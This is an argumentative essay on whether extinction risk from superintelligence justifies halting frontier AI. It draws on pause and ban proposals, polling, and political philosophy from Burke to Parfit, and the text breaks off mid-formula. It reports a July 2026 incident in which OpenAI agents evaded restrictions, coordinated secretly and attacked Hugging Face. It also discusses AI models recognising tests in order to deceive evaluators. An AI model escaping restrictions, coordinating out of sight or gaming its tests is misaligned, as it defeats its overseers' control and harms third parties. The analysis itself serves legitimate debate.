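# Does the risk of extinction from superintelligence justify halting AI, when societies accept other sweeping reforms?

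## What a halt to frontier AI means and how the argument for it runs

A halt to frontier AI is any enforced stop, temporary or permanent, to the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Scientists and politicians have called for one since 2023, and employees of AI companies have recently joined them. Their main reason is a fear that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Some critics think this danger is imaginary, while others take it seriously but think a halt would make things worse.

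The demand for a halt is puzzling partly because of who makes it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the entrepreneur Richard Branson among those who signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible. None of them has a record of opposing new technology. Bernie Sanders, the senator from Vermont, is not known for caution about social change either. He twice ran for president on a programme of sweeping economic reform, and in June 2026 he introduced a bill to create a public wealth fund from a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Three months later, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), he unveiled another bill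 that would ban superintelligence.

Reformers have often gone ahead with large reforms despite opponents' predictions of disaster. Advocates of a halt must therefore explain why their own prediction should count for more. They argue that people can repair the damage from a failed reform, but a superintelligence that goes wrong might leave nobody alive to do so.

### Superintelligence, frontier AI and extinction

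Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to military planning. No company has built it, though several have announced that they intend to. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use much the same definition in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and note that researchers have not agreed on one.

Frontier AI, unlike superintelligence, already exists. The term covers the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the research that extends them, so what counts as frontier changes. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is now far behind it. Advocates of a halt fear superintelligence and expect it to come out of frontier research, so their demands concern the systems companies are building today.

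Extinction means the death of all humans. The usual account of how AI might cause it begins with a loss of control. Roussel and colleagues describe a system that can deceive and manipulate people, copy itself and improve itself without human help. If such a system pursued goals that conflicted with human interests, people might be unable to stop it. Researchers' estimates of how likely this is differ widely. Extinction is also the extreme case of total collapse, in which a society loses its institutions together, including the ones it would need to recover.

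A person can take the risk seriously without supporting a halt. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. As Roussel and colleagues recount, Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it, and the three companies went on building more capable systems.

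### What would stop

The best-known proposals for a halt concern one kind of system or frontier AI research. Critics sometimes argue instead against halting all AI or technology in general.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has organised the two most prominent public calls for a halt. Its 2023 open letter concerned frontier research. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute wanted to stop only the largest training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), which very few companies could afford. Other AI research would continue, and people could still use products already on the market. The institute's 2025 statement is narrower and concerns only superintelligence. Several of its signatories are enthusiastic about other kinds of AI. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader,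 wants developers to move "rapidly" on tools that help cure diseases, and objects only to autonomous machines smarter than people.

A halt can also target something AI depends on. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* describes a March 2026 proposal from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on new data centres. The lawmakers said they aimed to protect the environment and local communities and to make sure workers benefit. Someone could support that moratorium and still think talk of extinction is absurd, so support for "stopping AI" in this sense is poor evidence of support for the argument from extinction.

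### Pause, prohibition and pacing

A pause is a halt meant to end after a set time or once a stated condition is met. The standard example is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), which more than 31,000 people eventually signed. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The pause was to be public and verifiable. During it, the laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

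The institute also argued that societies had paused technologies before. It cited human cloning and the editing of heritable human genes, and in its answers to questions it pointed to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists who had suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The institute answered the objection that rivals would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. The laboratories did not pause, and the letter is now mainly of historical interest, although its distinction between frontier training and AI in general has lasted.

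A prohibition has no planned end, or ends only if someone shows that the technology is safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until a scientific consensus had formed that developers could build such systems safely and keep them under control, and until the project also had "strong public buy-in". The institute counts about 134,000 signatories. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, insisted in a comment quoted by Hardin that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The disagreement is partly about terms. Development would stay forbidden until the conditions were met, which makes the proposal a prohibition as the term is used here, but Russell is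 right that nothing in the text makes it permanent.

Of the two conditions, scientific consensus bears on whether superintelligence would be safe, and public buy-in bears on who is entitled to decide. A signatory could therefore insist on public buy-in even for a superintelligence that every expert thought harmless.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*,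 the United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to keep superintelligence from being built anywhere.

The proposal gained much of its urgency from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, found ways around their restrictions. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an AI software company. Some people in the industry back the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, told its sponsors that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The bill still has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, and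 President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than the 2025 Statement does. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Statement's preamble, which thezvi reprints in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that significantly outperform *all* humans on essentially *all* cognitive tasks. Models already on sale arguably match people across a broad range of tasks, so the bill, read literally, might permanently ban systems that the Statement's signatories would leave alone.

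Pacing means slowing or staging frontier development without stopping it. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported that by August 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development. BNN Bloomberg's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) covers a similar appeal made a month later by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Many of the same fears motivate both pacing and a halt, and pacing is the main rival to a halt among people who share those fears.

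### What the public wants

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 percent chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the overall figure at 63 percent, with 16 percent unsure.

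Support for stopping AI development drops when a survey also offers the option of slowing it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave respondents four options for what US companies should do. Thirty percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

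Campaigners for a prohibition cite a higher number, which by coincidence is also 64 percent. It comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute released alongside its Statement. Before asking for opinions, the pollsters described "Superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and told respondents that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks. The 64 percent combines the 30 percent who said nobody should ever develop it with roughly another third who would allow it only once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Sixteen percent were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

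That survey comes closest to asking about the Statement's own proposal, but its figure depends on the reactions of many people who had only just learned about the technology from a paragraph of text. Two-thirds of respondents thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and about as many thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to. Among respondents who knew most about current AI, 79 percent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build it, compared with 48 percent of those who knew least.

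Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. The July incident and the September warnings came later and may have changed how many voters would name it.

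### The argument in five premises

Whether the risk of extinction justifies a halt depends on an argument, not on whether polls show that a halt would be popular. The argument needs two more terms. A society's means of correction are the people, institutions and knowledge by which it notices a mistake and undoes it. A reform is a change to some institutions that leaves the rest working and able to revise it. Suppose a country nationalises its railways and the trains get worse. The change may have been expensive, but the country can still undo it because its means of correction survive. Passengers complain, newspapers report the problems, a new government wins an election on a promise to sell the railways, and engineers who remember how the old system ran can help rebuild it.

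Advocates rarely set their case out in full. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Some changes leave a society's means of correction intact, and others may destroy them.
2. A change that may destroy the means of correction must meet a stricter standard than one that leaves them intact.
3. Developing superintelligence may destroy the means of correction.
4. A halt to frontier AI would not destroy them, or is less likely to.
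5. A halt would reduce the risk that superintelligence poses.

Together the first three premises imply that nobody should build superintelligence until it meets the stricter standard, but they do not determine how strict that standard should be. Requiring scientific consensus, as the Statement does, is one way to set the standard, and it puts the burden of proof on developers. The first three premises do not justify a halt by themselves, because a government might accept all of them and still have no safe or effective way to enforce one. Premises 4 and 5 are needed to complete the argument, and whether they are true depends on the kind of halt. A six-month pause on the largest training runs would need different evidence from a permanent worldwide ban.

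People who reject the first premise think that every large change puts some of a society's means of correction at risk, so reform and catastrophe differ only in degree. Those who reject the second would weigh extinction by its size and probability, like any other harm. Most opponents of the third regard AI as one more great social change, while a smaller group sees AI systems as humanity's successors, who could carry on its institutions. Critics of the fourth think the halt itself is the dangerous change, because enforcing it worldwide, as one draft treaty proposes, would take extraordinary powers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts that a pause may be needed at some point, but in September 2026 he rejected the fifth premise for a pause begun then. He asked Sanders, "Pause to do what?", as Tech Times UK reports, and told him that such a pause would make an AI takeover more likely.

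## Reforming part of a society and losing the whole of it

Long before AI, people distinguished between changes a society can correct and changes that may leave it unable to correct anything. Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament, used a version of this distinction against the French Revolution in 1790, and the philosopher Karl Popper used another against fascism and communism during the Second World War. Both accepted reform but objected to replacing a whole social order at once. Their reasons contain most of what an exact definition of the distinction needs.

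### Burke's repairs and Neurath's ship

Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), which people remember as an attack on revolution, also defends change. Burke wrote that a state with no way to change has no way to preserve itself. If nobody can amend a constitution, people may lose the parts of it they most wanted to keep.

Burke's examples are the two occasions when England had no king. In 1660 Parliament restored the monarchy after eleven years of republican rule, and in 1689 it gave the throne to William of Orange and his wife Mary after James II had fled. Burke argued that both times the English used the working parts of the constitution to repair the broken one, acting through their existing institutions rather than as separate individuals designing a country from nothing. He wanted to confine any such change to the "peccant part", the part at fault.

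France's National Assembly had instead started by abolishing institutions. Burke thought this took no skill, since an angry mob could pull down more in half an hour than careful people could build in a century. An untried plan also has an unfair advantage in debate, because everyone can see the faults of an old institution, but critics struggle to find the faults of one that has never existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*, Burke was cautious because he thought institutions carry practical wisdom that nobody can fully state, so reformers cannot know in advance everything they would lose. Before he would suggest any political project, Burke insisted, "I must see the means of correcting the plan".

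Burke never settles who decides which part of a society is at fault. A French peasant in 1789 might have said that most of the system was. The Revolution of 1688 was also less of a domestic repair than Burke makes it sound, since William of Orange arrived with a Dutch army.

The best-known image of repair without a fresh start comes from the Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath, whose 1921 essay *Anti-Spengler* compares people to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. Whenever they take out a beam, they must put in a new one at once, and the rest of the ship supports them while they work. A 1932 version, reproduced in *Otto Neurath's Isotype and his philosophy of language* (History and Philosophy of the Language Sciences, 2013), adds that the sailors can never take the ship apart in dry dock and rebuild it from the best components.

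Neurath used the ship to describe knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* explains that he thought scientists could revise any statement, even a report of an observation, and that none could serve as a fixed foundation for the rest. His politics were bolder than the image suggests. He was a socialist who favoured planning the economy, and he complained that his fellow Marxists had killed off utopian thinking. So the ship is a poor argument for keeping reforms small. But it does imply that during any rebuilding, large or small, enough of the ship must hold together at every moment to keep the crew afloat.

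### Popper's case for small changes

Popper left Austria before the war and wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand. He called it his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. In the ninth chapter, he contrasts the utopian engineer, who rebuilds everything to match a blueprint of the ideal society, with the piecemeal engineer, who looks for the worst existing evils and changes single institutions to remove them. Popper had already made the argument in a 1940 lecture, which leontrolski's *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022) reprints as a warning to programmers who want to rewrite working software from scratch.

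Popper thought people learned most from altering one institution at a time, because they could then tell what each change did. If a government introduces a new health insurance scheme, leaves most other things alone, and people start getting worse treatment, the scheme is the likely cause. If the government had also replaced the courts, the schools, the currency and the system of land ownership in the same year, nobody could tell which change had caused what.

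Someone who can act on failures also has to learn of them. Rebuilding a society causes hardship for many people over many years, so its planners must ignore many complaints. Popper argued that they cannot silence the unreasonable complaints without silencing the reasonable ones, and so they lose the information they would need to see that the plan was failing. *The Open Society as an Enemy* (Alexander, 2024) illustrates this with the Soviet planned economy. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins in an area and only 800 people died, workers still had to make the other 200. Planners judged success by how much raw material a factory used, so factories made bigger sofas, and chandeliers heavy enough to threaten the ceilings. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained about this in 1957, and his remedy was to have the planners set prices for goods.

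A government can adjust a failed insurance scheme fairly easily, and the damage is limited, but a failed blueprint for a whole society is harder to give up because people have made sacrifices for it and powerful interests depend on it. The work will also outlast the first generation of planners, whose successors may prefer a different ideal and begin tearing down what they inherited. Popper answered the objection that mechanical engineers plan entire factories in advance by saying that they can do so only because they and their predecessors have already made many small mistakes.

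Popper's politics follow the same pattern. He thought philosophers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule, and should have asked how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage. He defined democracies as "governments of which we can get rid without bloodshed" (Cornelissen, 2014, *Politics between philosophy and polemics*). Democracies also need traditions that make it hard for those in power to destroy the institutions that can remove them. In the argument about AI, a society's means of correction are a broader version of what Popper was trying to protect. He expected utopian planning to end in dictatorship because it needs strong central power, and critics of a worldwide halt now give the same warning about the halt.

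Popper himself noticed a weak point in his distinction. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, he conceded that the piecemeal and utopian approaches might not differ fundamentally, since "we have put no limits to the scope of a piecemeal approach". He answered that they differ in attitude. The piecemeal reformer keeps an open mind about how far a reform should go, while the utopian has decided beforehand that complete reconstruction is possible and necessary.

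Cornelissen doubts that this saves the distinction. Popper wrote that the knowledge for large-scale engineering does not exist "at present", which leaves open the possibility that small experiments might one day supply it. Wholesale reform would then be rational, and the success of the experiments would matter more than the size of the plan. This objection is strong against distinguishing reforms by their size or the planners' attitude, but much weaker against distinguishing them by whether people could still notice and repair a failure, because that question remains even when the planners are well informed and open-minded.

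Other critics think Popper's advice is too timid. Alexander accuses him of offering a false choice between fixing one problem at a time and rebuilding everything. Many problems are linked, so a society that changes one policy at a time can get stuck where any single change would make things worse, even though several together would make them better. *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering* (Afisi, 2020) reports a related complaint from the philosopher Gürol Irzik, who had his native Turkey in mind, that changing one thing at a time takes too long where many things need changing. Afisi, who sees the same urgency in Africa, recommends reforming many pieces at once and using statistics to separate their effects. Irzik admitted that when many things change at once, people often cannot tell which change produced which result. Larger reforms therefore make it harder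 to learn from mistakes, but a poor country may reasonably decide to accept this in order to reform faster.

### Four tests

A change stops being a reform and puts the whole at risk if its failure could take down the institutions that would have to repair the damage. On this definition a very large change can be a reform, and a technically small one can endanger everything. Four tests help to tell which is which:

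- How much changes at once?
- Can people reverse the change?
- Do the means of correction survive?
- Do outsiders remain who could help?

The amount of change matters for the reasons Burke and Popper gave. When less changes, people can more easily trace the cause of a failure, and they have more working institutions to repair it with. Reversing a reform need not restore the past exactly. A country that abandons a bad currency reform won't get its old prices back, but it can reach a tolerable position again.

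Whether a society can still correct its mistakes matters most. People who still have courts, newspapers, elections and engineers can often adapt even to a sweeping and permanent change, but without these they may be unable to undo even a small mistake.

Outside help plays little part in Burke's or Popper's reasoning, perhaps because both could assume that other countries would continue to exist. But its role is easy to see in Neurath's image of sailors without a dry dock, who can still survive a sinking if another ship is near.

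These tests concern what happens if a change turns out badly. They don't measure whether the change is good, since a government could introduce a cruel tax cautiously, reversibly and with every newspaper free to condemn it. Someone has to judge separately how likely a change is to turn out badly.

### Slavery, two collapsed regimes and farming

Each of the four historical changes below brought great upheaval, and in three of them many contemporaries foresaw disaster.

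| Change | How much changed at once | Could people reverse it? | Did the means of correction survive? | Did outsiders remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | One institution, on which whole economies depended | Yes | Yes, and they improved | Yes |
| French Revolution | Monarchy, nobility, church and law, within five years | In part | Barely, in 1793–94 | Yes |
| Soviet collapse | Ruling party, planned economy and union, within about two years | In part | Yes, though weakened | Yes |
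| Spread of farming | Little in any one generation | Not after populations had grown | Yes | Yes, for thousands of years |

Slaveholders in the Caribbean and the American South predicted that abolition would ruin their societies. It did end their way of life, and in the United States it came through a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers, but legislatures, courts and farms carried on. Abolition also proved reversible. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. Popper held that the people who suffer from an institution are well placed to judge it. Slavery had silenced those people, so ending it gave a society more ways to discover and correct its mistakes.

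The French Revolution comes much closer to the danger Burke described. He published his book in November 1790, before the Terror, and predicted that a popular general would end up as master of the country, nine years before Napoleon took power. In 1793 and 1794 the revolutionary authorities sentenced about 17,000 people to death, and people could be executed for criticising the government. Yet the National Convention, the elected assembly in whose name this was done, was still able to have Robespierre arrested in July 1794. The French later dropped the revolutionary calendar and brought back the monarchy, but they kept the metric system and never restored feudal dues. Burke was right about much of the suffering, but enough of France's institutions survived for the country to choose which changes to keep.

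The Soviet Union began with something close to utopian engineering and ended with a second sweeping change, in which its ruling party, its planned economy and the union all disappeared. This did terrible harm, and life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. Still, fifteen successor states took over the ministries, power stations and schools, and foreign governments sent loans and food. Popper claimed that people can get rid of a tyranny only by a successful revolution, and in most cases not at all. The end of the Soviet regime also counts against this claim, because Soviet leaders loosened their own controls on criticism and elections in the late 1980s, and the government in Moscow then fell with little bloodshed.

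Farming shows that even a gradual change can become irreversible. People in the Middle East began to cultivate crops more than 10,000 years ago, and people in China, Mexico and elsewhere did so independently. Nobody planned the transition, and it was so slow that hardly anyone would have noticed it in a single lifetime. Many early farmers were shorter and had more disease than the foragers before them, judging by their skeletons, so some might have had good reason to turn back. But by then farming had increased the population beyond what the land could support by hunting and gathering, and people coped by improving farming. Some writers now compare AI with this transition.

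Outsiders remained in all four cases, but this is weaker evidence that great changes are safe than it seems. Historians can study a society only if someone was left, at home or abroad, to write about it, so their cases cannot include a loss that left no one.

### Regimes, states, civilisations and the species

People who warn of "the end of society" often don't specify which society would end. When a regime falls, the country loses its rulers and their rules but keeps its officials, its roads and usually its borders. Spain replaced a dictatorship with a democracy in the late 1970s, and most civil servants kept their jobs. Losing the state itself is more serious. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the last of Poland in 1795, and there was no independent Polish state for 123 years. But Poles kept their language, their church and their memory of self-government, and they rebuilt the state in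 1918.

When a civilisation collapses, its people can also lose skills that no single government could replace. The palace kingdoms of Mycenaean Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, and people on the Greek mainland lost the ability to write. Greeks became literate again about four centuries later by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people of the eastern Mediterranean. If every literate society had collapsed at the same time, the Greeks would have had to reinvent writing.

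How widely a change spreads matters as much as how deep it goes. As economies become more connected, any given disaster leaves fewer people unaffected. A worldwide failure could leave billions alive with no one unaffected to help them. Even after a total collapse, the survivors might recover, since people have built civilisations from very little before. If humans went extinct, no one would be left to rebuild or to help.

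The four levels explain how someone can support a revolution and still want superintelligence stopped. A revolutionary is willing to lose a regime, and perhaps a state, in the hope of getting a better one, while advocates of a halt worry about losing the people who would live under the old regime or the new one.

### Devlin, Hart and warnings of disintegration

Conservatives have often warned that reforming one part of a society would bring down the rest. The best-known modern version of this warning comes from Patrick Devlin, an English judge. He and H. L. A. Hart, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, debated a report for the British government that recommended more liberal laws on prostitution and homosexuality, in lectures and essays from the late 1950s into the 1960s (*The Hart/Devlin Debate*, 2023).

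Devlin argued that shared ideas about good and evil hold a society together, so an established morality is as necessary to it as a working government. Since a society may use the law to protect its government from treason, he reasoned, it may in principle also use the law to protect its morality, even from private acts between consenting adults. He acknowledged that one such act would not bring a society down, and compared the problem to drunkenness. One man who gets drunk every night harms few people besides himself, but a country where half the population did so would be in serious trouble, and no theory can determine in advance how many drunkards are too many. Devlin also thought that the law should tolerate as much individual freedom as the society's integrity allows, and that it should be slow to act on new moral questions because the limits of what people will tolerate shift from one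 generation to the next.

Hart replied that Devlin's claim could be read in two ways. If it is the factual claim that societies fall apart when their shared morality weakens, it needs evidence, and Hart found none. He compared it to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. If Devlin instead treats a society's morality as part of what makes it that society, then any moral change destroys the old society and creates a new one by definition. A society could then be "destroyed" even though everyone is alive, the courts are open and people have only changed their minds about sex. In "Social Solidarity and the Enforcement of Morality" (University of Chicago Law Review, 1967), Hart considered another possible outcome, that a common morality might give way to several whose followers tolerate one another.

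Parliament legalised private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967, and British society did not disintegrate. The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* also questions Devlin's examples. Drinking and abortion might cause serious trouble if everyone practised them without limit, but so might birth control or having very large families, which people generally don't treat as threats to social order. Feinberg, in *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, expects most modern readers to find the disintegration thesis beyond saving, though he thinks Devlin's attacks on Hart's own position have more force. That may help explain why, according to *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, well over half the contributors to a 2013 journal issue on the debate thought Devlin had the better of it. A person can also reject Devlin's prediction and still think that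 the law may sometimes enforce morality.

Hart's dilemma is a good way to test any warning of ruin, including warnings about AI. A warning of human extinction doesn't play with definitions, because extinction is clearly more than a change in a society's character, but it still needs evidence. A speaker who predicts that AI will "end society as we know it" may mean only that jobs, schools and friendships will change, and that claim supports a halt no more than Devlin's supported keeping homosexuality illegal.

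### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit, near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100 percent.

A war that kills 99 percent of people is worse than peace, and a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit thought most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Counting deaths supports this view. With about 8 billion people alive today, the smaller war would kill about 7.9 billion, and killing everyone would add about 80 million more.

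Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was far greater. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, he wrote, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Eighty million survivors could eventually rebuild. By common estimates, roughly that many people were alive three thousand years ago. If humanity does not destroy itself, its history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole, and killing the last 1 percent of people would prevent the rest. Parfit expected utilitarians to agree because extinction would prevent the happiness that future people would have enjoyed. He expected people who care less about the sum of happiness and more about science, art and moral progress to agree because humanity would lose what it might still have achieved.

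His conclusion depends on several assumptions that a reasonable person could reject. Some philosophers think that people who never exist lose nothing, so their absence cannot make extinction worse. Someone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness would draw nearly the opposite conclusion. The comparison also assumes that the survivors of the smaller war could recover. If nuclear winter or disease were likely to kill them too, the difference between the two wars would be much smaller.

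Parfit's argument shows that extinction would be a far larger loss than a war that kills 99 percent of people, but not that it would be a different kind of loss, because he compares only how many future lives or achievements would be lost. The case for a difference in kind is that survivors of the war could respond to it. They could bury the dead, grow food, work out why the war began and try to prevent another. After extinction nobody could do any of this, however large or small a value one places on the future.

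A critic might answer, correctly, that nobody would be left to need a correction either. The difference in kind therefore can't show how bad extinction would be. But people deciding whether to risk extinction still cannot justify the risk by promising to fix the damage afterwards, which is how Popper justified his experiments. Someone who rejects Parfit's reasoning about future generations can accept this and also weigh the deaths of 8 billion living people.

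### When small reforms add up

If piecemeal reform is safe and total replacement is dangerous, a long series of reforms seems hard to classify, because it can add up to total replacement. Britain in 1800 had no mass electorate, no railways and no public health service, and its colonies had slavery. Hardly any of its institutions work today as they did then, so someone could argue that the British lost their whole society without noticing.

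*Otto Neurath, 1882--1945* quotes Neurath as saying that sailors can give their ship a completely new shape, using its old timber and driftwood, as long as they work gradually. They can replace every plank without the ship ever sinking. Throughout their reforms, the British kept the ability to object to each change and reverse it, and they extended that ability as more people gained the vote. The objection would succeed if destroying a society just meant making it very different, but Hart had good reasons for rejecting that use of "destroy".

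Reforms are more troubling when they remove a society's means of correcting its mistakes. Popper's "paradox of freedom" is that a free people can use its freedom to choose a tyrant. A people can also give up its freedom gradually. When Augustus became the first Roman emperor, he kept the Senate, the consuls and the elections, and he could find republican precedents for many of his powers. A Roman might have found each grant of power tolerable on its own, but together they left citizens with no lawful way to remove their ruler. Researchers who write about "gradual disempowerment" fear that people could similarly lose control to AI systems through many small, convenient delegations.

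The farmers' experience adds a second difficulty, because they could have reversed each step when they took it but could not reverse the whole series. Testing reforms one at a time is therefore not enough. People also need to assess the combined effect of a series of reforms while they can still reverse it.

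## Why trial and error fails when a mistake cannot be undone

Governments usually learn whether a reform works by trying it. This works only if people survive to see the result and try something else. If a failure could kill everyone, it seems sensible to ask for better evidence before starting. This is the second premise of the case for a halt, and even some well-known critics of precaution accept a version of it. It is harder to decide how much evidence to demand and who should have to produce it.

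### A single attempt with many parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), he compares building artificial superintelligence (ASI) with projects that failed even though the people in charge understood them far better than AI developers understand their models.

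Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976. Nobody could go there to repair it, so its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 NASA sent an update to protect the ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

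Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought an invading army would need at least three days to get through, and probably a week, which would give French troops time to arrive. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly enough to defeat France.

A project may allow only one attempt even if its parts allow many. In 1929, France had fought Germany before, the next war would contain many battles, and losing one of them would not lose the country, but France had only one war in which to get its defences right. A general who concluded that the army would have plenty of chances to learn would have been making what Yudkowsky calls a fallacy of composition. A shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but it usually gets one chance to succeed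 before the money runs out. AI companies can train many systems and survive many accidents, but they could not try again after a bad enough mistake with a superintelligence.

One reader asked in the comments whether this argument adds anything to the fact that extinction is permanent, which is equally true of extinction by asteroid. Another replied that if people see an asteroid early enough, they can try again before it hits if their first mission to deflect it fails. With a superintelligence, a failed attempt could itself prevent any further attempts.

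The Maginot Line is a weaker example than the Viking lander. One commenter argued that the forts did their job of forcing a single decisive battle, and that France fell because its field army lost that battle. Germany also had only one chance to carry out its plan and succeeded, so a project that allows one attempt can work. And France was liberated in 1944 because Britain, the United States and others were still fighting, whereas no allies would remain after an extinction.

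### What people can learn from weaker systems

The most important reply to Yudkowsky is that developers can practise on AI systems too weak to kill anyone. He agrees that this teaches them something but doubts it can teach them enough. NASA tested its Mars Observer probe on Earth and knew the relevant physics, but lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. Ground tests had not reproduced those conditions.

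Unlike a spacecraft, a clever enough AI can work out whether it is being tested, which makes its test results harder to trust. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, since a sensible thief would repay the ten dollars to get the billion.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that each level of AI capability carries some chance of a catastrophe nobody can recover from, and that this chance depends on what people have already done with weaker systems. They can lower it by studying how those systems go wrong, strengthening the world's defences, and having AI do some of the safety research. Marks also expects the dangerous period to end, either in catastrophe or with AI systems that can handle their successors safely. He accepts that there will be some attempts where failure would be irreversible. He disagrees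 with Yudkowsky about how much of the experience with weaker systems will apply to more capable ones, and he is right that the essay gives no way to measure this.

In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, distinguished how new an attempt is from how bad failure would be. Realistic tests can make an attempt less new, while monitoring and backup systems can make a failure easier to recover from. Kokotajlo still expects several attempts that are both new and critical. If there were two, each with an independent one-in-three chance of failing, the chance that both would succeed would be about 44 percent.

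The July 2026 incident at OpenAI gives each side some support. AI agents escaped their restrictions, people found out, and lawmakers and developers could respond. But those agents failed to hide what they had done, and developers can't assume that more capable ones will fail too. Another commenter compared this to fearing that a large nuclear weapon might set fire to the atmosphere. Exploding one a tenth of the size wouldn't show that the large one was safe. Small steps reduce the danger only if there is good reason to think the result of one applies to the next, and developers who rely on experience with weaker systems should have to give that reason.

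### The arithmetic of ruin

Ruin, in probability theory, is a loss after which a gambler can't place another bet. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, applied the idea to whole societies. Suppose that each exposure to a danger carries a probability *p* of ruin, and that the exposures are independent. The chance of surviving *n* of them is

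$$(1-p)^n$$

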